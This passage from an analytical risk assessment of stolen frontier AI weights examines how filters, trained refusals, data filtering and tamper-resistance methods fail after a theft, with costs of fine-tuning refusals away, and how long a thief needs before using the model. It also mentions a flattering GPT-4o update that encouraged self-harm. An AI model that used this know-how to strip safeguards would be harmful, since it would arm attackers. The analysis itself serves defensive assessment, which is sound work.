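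Nevo was right that overcoming these obstacles costs little compared with training. Thirty engineers at $300,000 a year cost $9 million, about a ninth of what GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. But the middle-sized state may not have 30 suitable engineers at any price, and secrecy would stop it from recruiting openly. The developer can narrow these ranges considerably by finding out whether its settings files and serving software were stolen with the weights. If they were, the thief doesn't have to work out the settings and can check its own software against a correct version.

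## Would the safeguards survive?

Most of the safeguards would not survive. The filters and monitoring stay on the developer's servers, and the thief can cheaply remove the trained refusals. The stolen model lacks any knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data, and this is the only protection with a real chance of lasting. But it covers a few subjects at most, and a thief with the right experts can teach the model what is missing.

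### Where each safeguard sits

| Safeguard | Where it sits | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | Separate programs on the developer's servers | Lost at once |
| Monitoring, identity checks and account bans | The developer's servers and staff | Lost at once |
| Corrections to faults found later | The developer's future versions | Never reach the thief's copy |
| Trained refusals | The weights | Remain until the thief removes them |
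| Knowledge suppressed after training ("unlearning") | The weights | Remains hidden until the thief revives it |
| Knowledge left out of the training data | Nowhere in the weights | Stays missing until the thief supplies it |

The filters don't help the developer even if the thief copied them too. Some developers publish filters with their open-weight models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who has the model can trivially switch the filters off.

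Casper and colleagues also describe a correction that a thief would miss. In April 2025, outside evaluators found that an update to GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version. Someone who had stolen the faulty version would still have it.

For hacking, developers of closed models seem to rely heavily on safeguards outside the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a July study by the British and American governments' AI testing centres, compared American closed models with Kimi K3, a large Chinese open-weight model. The centres switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to reduce refusals and measure the models' maximum capabilities. A thief would get roughly the version they tested. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or from attacking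 a simulated network, so a thief who stole a similar model would not need to remove its safeguards to use it for hacking.

### How well do trained refusals hold?

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests near the end of training, after it has learned most of what it knows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, describes the argument that this training often adds only a suppressive "wrapper" and leaves the abilities underneath intact. If so, a thief would only have to undo the wrapper and wouldn't need to teach the model anything dangerous.

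*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test, tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions that other researchers had hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless answer, to 1, for a specific and convincing one. It counted only cases in which the model remained useful, meaning that its score on a hard general exam fell by no more than a tenth, for example from 45 to about 40 per cent.

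Every model reached at least 0.74 under the most effective attack, and ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Greater size didn't help either. In a smaller follow-up, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version under the same kind of attack.

The limit on lost ability matters because a careless thief can ruin the model. When Hossain and colleagues ignored the limit and maximised harmful answers, one model's exam score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. Such a model would answer any request, but its answers might be too poor to help. A careful thief can avoid this by testing the model's abilities while removing its safeguards.

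Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more likely to answer harmful requests, with little loss of ability. If the middle-sized state fine-tuned the example model to write better in its own language, it might unintentionally weaken the refusals.

When a model's weights are public, criminals and extremists don't need to remove its safeguards themselves. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, reports on a pilot test of whether AI models would help terrorists and describes an "almost complete absence of guardrails" on open-weight models modified in this way.

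Most thieves could easily afford the fine-tuning needed to remove the safeguards. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights, may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The example model is larger than the ones researchers usually test, but fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens would cost only about $114 in rented computing. A group that went to the trouble of stealing a frontier model probably also has the skill and the incentive to remove its safeguards, since getting the model to run at all is usually harder. Bengio and colleagues note that many users of open-weight models lack one or the other.

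### OpenAI's worst-case study of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its open-weight models, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical experts, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. The middle-sized state fits that description fairly well. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best internal training methods.

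Training gpt-oss to stop refusing cut its refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its general abilities. This is probably the best evidence about closed models, because OpenAI had given gpt-oss its latest safety training. If that training were much more durable than what other open-weight developers use, the refusals should have been harder to remove.

They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They compared both versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, then a leading closed model from OpenAI. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 that didn't refuse requests. Where they could, they also compared the models with human experts.

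The extra training made a large difference in biology. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version did better than human experts. The modified version did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

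The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The model improved slightly on professional-level hacking puzzles, but by less than the margin of error. It couldn't complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints, and neither could o3. gpt-oss had never refused a request in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because of problems such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but so many failures on a live network would probably attract attention.

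OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged that the model did not reach "High" capability in either field, even after this training. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to the biological abilities available to everyone, but would not advance them much.

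A real attacker might do somewhat better, because OpenAI's training sets were small, its agent software was basic, and it didn't try putting back the biology documents it had removed from the training data. But it also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them and made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was.

The reassuring conclusion applies only to gpt-oss. A stolen frontier model may be above the "High" level before the thief changes anything. According to UK AISI / CAISI, four closed models had completed a simulated attack on a small corporate network by July 2026.

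The study's method is more useful than its verdict because a developer can repeat the exercise on the stolen version, and ideally would have done so before the theft. The study also found that most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from the web browser, and that further training in cybersecurity added almost nothing. A version without refusals, which developers such as Anthropic already keep for safety testing, may therefore give a reasonable first estimate of what a thief can get from the model, without the full exercise.

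### Can a developer keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights?

Refusals fail because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, so some researchers have tried to prevent models from ever learning it. In the main experiment, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary data and others on data with documents about dual-use biology (biology that could help either medicine or weapons) filtered out. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. Tests detected no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models.

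O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on relevant scientific text. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training could withstand.

The attack took little compute in absolute terms. It ran for about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 to rent. The criminal group's three servers could process the same number of tokens with the example model in about five hours. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the amount of compute is small, and add that anyone who can manage 100 steps can almost certainly manage thousands.

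The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection from a project costing over $200,000, and its research papers are a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. They think collecting good enough text might take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of experts' time. A state with its own biologists could do this, but a criminal group without any might not know which documents to look for.

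Filtering also does little if the thief gives the model the missing information along with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, reduced this problem, but no combination of defences they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied passages. They point out, though, that anyone who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help.

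The second gap is that filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. Removing toxic text doesn't reliably prevent a model from being abusive or from trying to help with a harmful request, since neither requires rare facts. Hacking is a difficult case because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws has probably learned most of what it needs to exploit them. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering could separate offensive from defensive knowledge.

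Assessors can't rely on a developer's statement alone that it filtered its training data. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous biology and cut several biology datasets by about half. To check the effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had learned from the full datasets. With refusals removed from both models, they did about equally well in biology. Other developers filter for different things. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves filtering for specific harms to future work.

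More precise filters may do better. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. With this method, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at predicting medical text as an ordinary model trained with about a 7,000th of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for frontier models, but the models tested were about a thousand times smaller than the example model.

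### Why do tamper-resistant models keep failing?

Researchers have also tried to train finished models so that fine-tuning can't easily undo their safeguards. Casper and colleagues found that the developers of these methods often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred fine-tuning steps.

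Some of the difference comes from the choice of attack. The inventors usually test their method against a narrow set of attacks, often the same kind they trained the model to resist, but an attacker can use another kind or change the settings. Hossain and colleagues demonstrated this with a method called Booster. Against a deliberately weak attack, a carefully tuned version cut one model's score for harmful answers from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 for every version they tried.

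Seven such methods were tested on three models, and none reliably withstood the full set of attacks. Four made almost no difference on the two models that already had safety training. Two others damaged the Llama models so badly that their scores on the general exam fell from around 40 per cent to below 10, yet the models still gave harmful answers after an attack. A developer couldn't sell a model that damaged, so a thief is unlikely to steal one.

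Unlearning, which tries to erase particular knowledge from a finished model, has a similar record. Rathi and Radford argue that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it. Teaching the model falsehoods hasn't worked well either. O'Brien and colleagues mixed deliberately wrong biology into the later part of training and found no convincing benefit. In some cases, fine-tuning on the false documents improved the models' scores on questions about biological threats, perhaps by making them more familiar with the subject in general.

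The most promising recent idea is to suppress knowledge throughout training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered medical documents out of the training data, then regularly interrupted training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They measured resistance by counting the tokens of medical text the model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

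| Method, for a model with 1 billion parameters | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 100,000 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 150,000 |
| Filtering individual words | 230,000 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing during training | 2.1 million |

The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times for the smallest model to 20 times for the largest, with little damage to other abilities. But the criminal group could still process 2.1 million tokens with the example model in about two minutes. A larger model might need more. If the requirement stays at the same share of the original training data, about 0.01 per cent, a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would need 2 billion, which the group could process in a day and a half.

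These figures make filtering look far weaker than O'Brien and colleagues found, since 100,000 tokens were enough to undo it instead of more than 300 million. The results probably differ mainly because the two studies measured different things. A model can quickly learn the vocabulary and style of medical articles, which makes their text easier to predict, without learning the facts it would need to answer expert questions. An assessor should care more about whether the model knows the facts, and most about whether it can help with a whole project, which neither study measured.

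### Do these results apply to a large closed model?

Nobody has published a comparable attack on the weights of a leading closed model. The filtering experiments used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, and even gpt-oss is one-seventeenth the size of the example model. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported testing malicious fine-tuning before release.

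The results on refusals probably carry over to a stolen frontier model. They hold for models from several developers and across a wide range of sizes, including gpt-oss, which was safety-trained by a leading laboratory. A secret design would slow the thief down, since public fine-tuning software may not support it, but the thief has to solve most of that problem anyway to run the model.

Filtering is harder to predict. It became more effective with model size in the medical experiments, but larger models also learn more from each example, so they may learn more from the few dangerous documents that a filter misses. A very capable model might also work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless science, or look it up with a web browser. Casper and colleagues list both the effect of size and the possibility of dangerous abilities emerging from harmless data as unsolved problems.

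### What should an assessor assume?

By default, an assessor should assume that the filters, monitoring and refusals offer no protection and that the thief's model will attempt anything it is asked to do. The assessment should start from the developer's test results for a version without refusals, because results for the public product could be badly misleading. For hacking, there is no good reason to assume any other protection.

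This makes it close to certain that the safeguards would fail, which is one of the six questions in the chain. If the other five probabilities stay at 90 per cent, the chance of serious damage rises from about 53 to 59 per cent.

Biology and chemistry may deserve some credit for missing knowledge, if the developer can show most of the following:

- It has records of what it removed from the training data, and the thief did not also take the removed documents.
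- The model does clearly worse on dangerous subjects than a similar model trained on unfiltered data. (This is the test that gpt-oss failed.)
- An outside team has tried to restore the knowledge in the same version that the thief took, with at least the budget and expertise of the suspected thief.
- The team also gave the model a web browser and relevant documents, and measured its general abilities to make sure that it hadn't simply broken the model.

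If evidence like this led assessors to put the thief's chance of restoring the knowledge at 30 per cent, their estimate of the chance of serious biological damage would fall from 59 to about 18 per cent. The chance of restoring the knowledge should be higher for a state with a biological research programme than for a criminal group, because the state already employs people who know what the model is missing.

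Even a good test result goes out of date. A failed attack shows only that one team didn't succeed with the methods it knew, and the thief can keep trying in private for years, using every new technique that researchers publish. The developer should therefore repeat the tests on the stolen version as better attacks appear, even after it stops selling the model.

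## How long would it take from theft to use?

A well-prepared thief could probably rely on the example model within days or weeks of stealing it, while a badly prepared one might need most of a year. Nobody has documented a thief using a stolen frontier model, so any timeline depends mostly on judgement. The measured dates come from leaks of much smaller models and from open-weight releases.

### Which stages can overlap?

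The thief must do six jobs. It can prepare for all of them before the theft, but it must finish some before it can finish others.

| Stage | What it has to wait for | What the thief can do earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Nothing | Rent or reassign them before the theft |
| Getting the model to run | Enough chips for one copy | Study the files and write software |
| Repairing the copy | A version that runs correctly | Decrypt the files and put the pieces together |
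| Removing safeguards | A version that runs correctly | Rehearse on an open-weight model |
| Fitting the model to a task | A version that runs and doesn't refuse | Write practice tasks and agent software |
| Training the users | The finished model, but only for final practice | Practise with an open-weight model |

A thief repairs a compressed copy by training it further, so the thief must first have chips and software that runs the model. The thief can remove the refusals in the same training run.

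Training the users depends least on the stolen model. Analysts or hackers can spend months learning to work with an open-weight model, then switch.

In days, plausible low and high estimates for the three thieves are:

| Stage | Criminal group | Middle-sized state | Leading AI state | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | 0–30 | 7–60 | 1–14 | Judged |
| Getting the model to run | 2–90 | 3–120 | 2–60 | Judged; measured only for public designs |
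| Repairing the copy | 0–7 | 0–14 | 0–3 | Computing time calculated, the rest judged |
| Removing safeguards | 1–14 | 1–14 | 1–7 | Computing time calculated, the rest judged |
| Fitting the model to a task | 0–180 | 7–60 | 3–30 | Computing time calculated, the rest judged |
| **All technical work** | 3–321 | 18–268 | 7–114 | Sum of the rows above |
| Training the users | 1–30 | 30–365 | 7–180 | Judged |
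| **Time to use** | 3–321 | 30–365 | 7–180 | The longer of the technical work and the training |

The low figures are for a complete, uncompressed copy of a model with a familiar design, stolen together with its settings and serving software. The high figures are for a compressed copy of a model with an unusual design, run on Huawei chips in the case of the two states.

The criminal group's repair time assumes that a billion tokens of retraining is enough and that the group rents the extra memory it needs. If the copy needed years of retraining, the group would probably sell the file or give up. The 180 days for fitting the model to a task is how long the group's chips would need to train it in one skill with reinforcement learning. A group that only wants the model to answer questions can skip that stage.

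Criminals without their own servers might try to hijack some. Clark, in a newsletter on AI research, describes a demonstration of a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next. The worm ran an open-weight model on AI chips in the machines it had broken into. That model fitted on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the example model needs at least 15 H200s with fast connections between them, so the criminals would have to take over a whole cluster without its owner noticing.

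For the middle-sized state, preparing the users would take longer than preparing the model. Its engineers might finish in 18 days, but thousands of officials could take between a month and a year to learn when to trust the model and how to fit it into their work. If the officials couldn't start learning until the model was ready, the high estimate would rise from 365 days to 633. A team of ten experienced hackers would need far less training, so the state could use the model to attack networks long before its ministries were using it.

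### What happened when smaller models leaked?

Three leaks give a rough idea of how quickly outsiders can run and adapt a model.

| Model | Leak | First public use | First adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | Early October 2022 | By 11 October | Users had the tools by 11 October |
| Meta's LLaMA | 3 March 2023 | 4 March | 13 March |
| Mistral's Miqu | About 28 January 2024 | By about 30 January | 31 January |

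NovelAI sells AI-generated stories and pictures. In October 2022 it announced a leak of some of its software and source code, and its image model leaked too. novelai.dev's *新闻*, a Chinese-language log of news about free image software, records that by 11 October a new setting in a popular free program had brought users' pictures close to those of NovelAI's paid service. Users could also train hypernetworks, small add-ons that change what an image model produces.

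NovelAI's features around the model took longer to work out. The log has no record before 9 November of anyone understanding what two of them, Variation and Enhance, did to a picture. Both were simple. Variation, for example, just fed the picture back into the model at a fixed strength. Users may not have tried very hard, since they could already make the pictures they wanted.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta was giving the weights only to approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* dates the leak to 3 March, when a download link appeared on the forum 4chan. By the next day, a user quoted in gHacks' *Brace for impact* was running the smallest version in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory.

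*Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023) reproduces in full the best record of the following weeks, a leaked memo by a Google researcher. On 12 March someone ran LLaMA, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny hobbyist computer. On 13 March Stanford released Alpaca, a version trained to follow instructions, and a programmer showed how to do similar training within hours on one gaming graphics card. Stanford may well have had Meta's permission to use the weights, so the ten days between the leak and Alpaca do not necessarily measure what the leak made possible.

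The adapted versions improved quickly. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduces a chart in which GPT-4 graded several models' answers, with ChatGPT's set at 100 per cent. LLaMA scored 68 per cent, Alpaca 76 per cent two weeks later, and a third version, Vicuna, 92 per cent a week after that. The Google memo calls this grading method suspect but agrees that Vicuna, which cost $300 to train, was clearly better than earlier versions.

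Harmful uses followed the leak within about three months, possibly much sooner. GNET (2023), a research network on extremism and technology, reported in June that far-right users of 4chan had used the leaked model to develop chatbots that imitated victims of violence.

Miqu is the closest of the three to a thief's compressed copy. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's public Llama 2. Someone posted the files on or about 28 January 2024. *152334H/miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) shows that another user had converted them back to 16-bit numbers by 30 January. The conversion didn't restore the precision lost in compression, but it made the model usable with ordinary training software. A day later, Undi and IkariDev released *NeverSleep/MiquMaid-v1-70B*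 (2024), a version they had fine-tuned in a quick experiment.

Even this easy conversion went wrong at first. The 16-bit version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, arranges the blocks of weights "less wrongly" than someone else's earlier attempt, according to its notes.

### Why these leaks are a poor guide

All three leaks make a thief's technical work look easier than it is. Meta had published LLaMA's code, Miqu used a public design, and NovelAI's model worked with a free program that people already had. The largest of the leaked language models had about 70 billion parameters, one twenty-ninth as many as the example model, and the first person to report running LLaMA used a version a tenth that size.

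Thousands of people also worked on the leaked models at once and shared what they learned, and the table gives the dates when the first of them succeeded. If each of 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of getting a model to run on the first day, at least one is almost certain to succeed, but a single secret team with the same chance will probably fail.

In other ways, adapting a stolen frontier model would be easier than the leaks suggest. LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation, so researchers had to add that training to make Alpaca and Vicuna. A stolen frontier model usually has it already. The people who adapted LLaMA were also mostly academics and hobbyists with a few hundred dollars to spend, whereas a state can pay for full-time engineers and thousands of chips.

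Recent open-weight models are closer in size to the example model, and people run them just as quickly. Free software could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the day of its release, although getting it to run well took weeks on some chips. People also form opinions of new models quickly. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, won praise over a single weekend in June for matching Claude Opus 4.8 as an agent.

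These releases suggest a gap of several weeks between running a model and running it well. They still understate how long a thief would need, because chip companies can prepare for a public release with the model's developer. Two days is therefore a reasonable low estimate when the design is familiar and the thief has also stolen the software, but it would be reckless to assume that every thief could work that fast, or that none could.

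### Would AI itself shorten the delay?

Rivals with the same stolen model could still get very different amounts of use from it. In *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) expects the differences to come from computing power, "adaptation time" and utilisation, meaning how well they put the model to use. Greenblatt thinks computing power matters most, because the AI systems can speed up the other two.

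Greenblatt expects that a determined state could easily steal the first models that make AI researchers' work ten times faster, and that one will probably also steal the first models that outperform top human experts. Only later, much more capable models would be safe, partly because AI would by then be helping to protect them. If China obtains the key models by theft, the quality of its own AI companies has less effect on how good a model it has and more on how fast it can adapt the stolen one.

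A rough calculation supports Greenblatt's ranking. Suppose the leading AI state takes its full 180 days to start using the example model, while the middle-sized state takes only 30. By the end of the first year, the leading state's 2.4 million agents have done 444 million agent-days of work, and the middle-sized state's 24,000 agents have done 8 million. The leading state starts five months later but gets 55 times as much work from the model. Greenblatt concludes that export controls would have to cover the chips used for inference as well as those needed for large training runs.

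The ranking could easily be reversed for a thief that needs only a little output. A group planning one cyberattack may need only a few agents for a week, but it has to start before defenders fix the flaw it wants to use.

AI probably shortens some stages much more than others. A reader commenting on the forecast *AI 2027* argued that excellent engineers can already turn a new paper into working code within hours. If so, coding agents would save a leading AI state only a little time in getting a familiar design to run. They would help the criminal group and the middle-sized state more, because those have fewer skilled engineers.

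Utilisation is harder to speed up, because many of the delays are not technical. Officials need clearance to know that the model exists, managers have to decide which of its answers to trust, and somebody has to connect it to databases that may be decades old. A thief also needs the means to act on the model's output. One reply to Greenblatt's post asks who would win a war if both sides had the same AI, but one had ten times as much computing power and the other had five times as many drones.

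### The theft in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scenario of a state using stolen weights. In February 2027, Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to copy Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain. They take about 4 per cent of it from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, then "scrambles" to get the model running efficiently. By August it has tested the model, put it to work and trained it further, but its research still moves at only half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips.

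The scenario doesn't say exactly when DeepCent can rely on the stolen model, but figures in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), imply an answer. In December 2026, AI makes DeepCent's research 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI. In April 2027, two months after the theft, AI makes it 4 times as fast. So within two months DeepCent must have the model running on a large scale and its researchers using it every day.

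That is possible for a leading AI state, which might take 7 to 180 days to put stolen weights to use. DeepCent is also unusually well prepared. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and have probably stolen its methods and some of its code, and the government has already gathered 40 per cent of the country's AI computing power at one site.

A fourfold speed-up still looks high. In January, before the theft, Agent-2 only tripled the speed of its own developer's progress. The model improves with further training in the scenario, but DeepCent would have to get it running, improve it and reorganise its research around it in about eight weeks. In the same scenario, the American military adopts AI slowly because of bureaucracy and purchasing rules. An AI company can move faster than an army, but a thief that wants the model for its army should expect some of the same delays.

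Kokotajlo and colleagues also assume that China steals weights only once, because OpenBrain improves its security straight afterwards. After a second theft, the thief could probably use the weights much sooner than after the first, since it would already have the chips, the software and a trained team. An assessor who knows of an earlier theft by the same state should start from the low estimates.

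Another reader of the scenario objected that it underrates China. The reader estimated that China was five years behind in 2023 and perhaps three months behind in 2025, and would be ahead by 2026 if the trend continued. A thief that had already caught up could adapt a stolen model very quickly, though it would have less reason to steal one. The gap had not closed by June 2026. GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.8 as an agent, but Anthropic already had two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios reported that the US government was still debating how to release them.

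The interval between theft and use matters more than the dates in the scenario. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI to arrive, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later.

### Why the clock starts at the theft

The thief can start work as soon as it has the files, whether or not anyone has noticed the theft. An assessor who counts from the day the theft was discovered will therefore estimate a date for the thief to be ready that is too late by as long as the theft went undetected.

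Time left = time to use − time since the theft

If the middle-sized state needs 120 days to start using the stolen model and the developer discovers the theft after 90, the developer has 30 days left to prepare. If the developer takes 120 days or longer to discover the theft, the state may already be using the model.

Nobody knows how long a theft of weights would go unnoticed. In *AI 2027*, an AI system that monitors OpenBrain's network spots the transfer the same morning. Dean assumes that the US government would find out within a month. Ten people Dean asked at a security workshop put the chance of that at 46.9 per cent for a theft by a state in 2027. Dean raised the figure because the government in the scenario is paying closer attention to AI companies. Ten people are a very small sample, but by their estimate a state would be about as likely as not to have at least a month's head start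 on the government.

Suppose the leading AI state's time to use is equally likely to be any number of days from 7 to 180. The chance that it is already using the model when the developer discovers the theft is then:

| Days before discovery | Chance that the thief is already using the model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 30 | 13% |
| 90 | 48% |
| 180 or more | 100% |

The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, longer than the highest estimate for any of the three thieves. If a weight theft goes undetected for that long, the assessor should assume the thief can already use the weights.

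A long delay also makes the rest of the estimate worse, because the thief has had time to rent chips, hire engineers and come back for newer versions of the model. The developer may also have deleted its logs, so the assessor has to allow for more stolen files. If the suspect is an intelligence service, the fact that nobody has seen the stolen model in use is only weak evidence that it hasn't been used, because intelligence services are less likely to give themselves away than criminals who run scams or attack companies.

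The date of the theft may be uncertain. A careful intruder might spread the copying over weeks to avoid a spike in traffic, and its engineers could study the first pieces while the rest arrived. The time from theft to use should be counted from when the copy is complete, because the model can't run before then, but the thief may already have done much of the work of getting it to run.

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 July that an intruder had access to the weights from 1 January to 1 June, and can't tell when the copying finished. The thief could have had the model for between 30 and 181 days. If the thief is the leading AI state, the chance that it is already using the model ranges from 13 to 100 per cent, so finding the date of the last transfer could help the assessor more than any further study of the thief's engineers.

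## How much would the thief gain over what it already had?

A thief would often gain much less than the model's test results suggest, because many thieves could get something nearly as good in another way. The best free models are about three months behind the best public ones in general ability and about six months behind in hacking. A thief gains most from a model that the developer hasn't released yet, because nobody outside the company can buy access to it or train a copy on its answers.

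### Why the model's abilities overstate the damage

Marginal gain is what the thief can do with the stolen model that it couldn't do with its best alternative. Suppose a criminal group trying to break into a company's network would succeed 10 per cent of the time without AI, 50 per cent with the best open-weight model and 60 per cent with the stolen one. A developer that compares its model with no AI will find a gain of 50 percentage points. Only 10 of those points result from the theft, because the group could have gained the other 40 by downloading a free model.

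The developer therefore has to run its tests on the alternatives too, and give them the same advantages. If it removes the refusals from its own model but not from the open-weight one, or gives only its own model good agent software, the theft will look more harmful than it was.

On easy tasks, the stolen model may be the worse choice. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both always solved. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. A group with three servers would do better to run the cheaper model on easy tasks and save the stolen one for work the cheaper model can't do.

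### What are the alternatives?

| Alternative | What the thief needs | What the stolen model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model | A download and some chips | A few months' lead in ability |
| Paid or hijacked access to the same model | An account | No filters, no monitoring, no risk of a ban, and use before release |
| Distillation | Many accounts, and the means to train a model | The full model, sooner |
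| The thief's own models | Its own AI industry | Depends on how good they are |

The best alternative to the stolen model depends on both the thief and its purpose. If the middle-sized state wants to translate foreign newspapers, a paid account will do. It would be very unlikely to send intercepted messages to an American company, so its best alternative for those is to run an open-weight model on its own chips. A criminal who wants help with a weapon can't rely on a paid account, because the developer's filters may block the questions and its staff may notice them.

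The thief's own models are the hardest alternative to judge, since the best ones may be secret. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, written in July, asked what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. Four contributors put the chance that the state would keep such a model for itself at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. The most worried contributor argued that a frontier model is easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because nobody outside China knows how many AI chips it has or what they are used for. If China has a secret model, an assessor who looks only at its published ones will overestimate what it gained from the theft.

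### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first public closed model that scored as high on a general index of ability. On 3 December the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

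Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks the models can handle, measured by how long a person would take. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* gives an average for Chinese models since 2023.

The lag seems to be longer in hacking. AISI gave models 70 short problems and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, did as well on the short problems as closed models released 4 months before it. On the network it got only as far as a model nearly 7 months older, although AISI considers this weaker evidence because it used fewer simulated networks than problems. Three months later, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index that combines many hacking tests. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the index, between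 GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162) (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model | 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best American open-weight model | 6 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 months |
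| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Just Security | Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 months |

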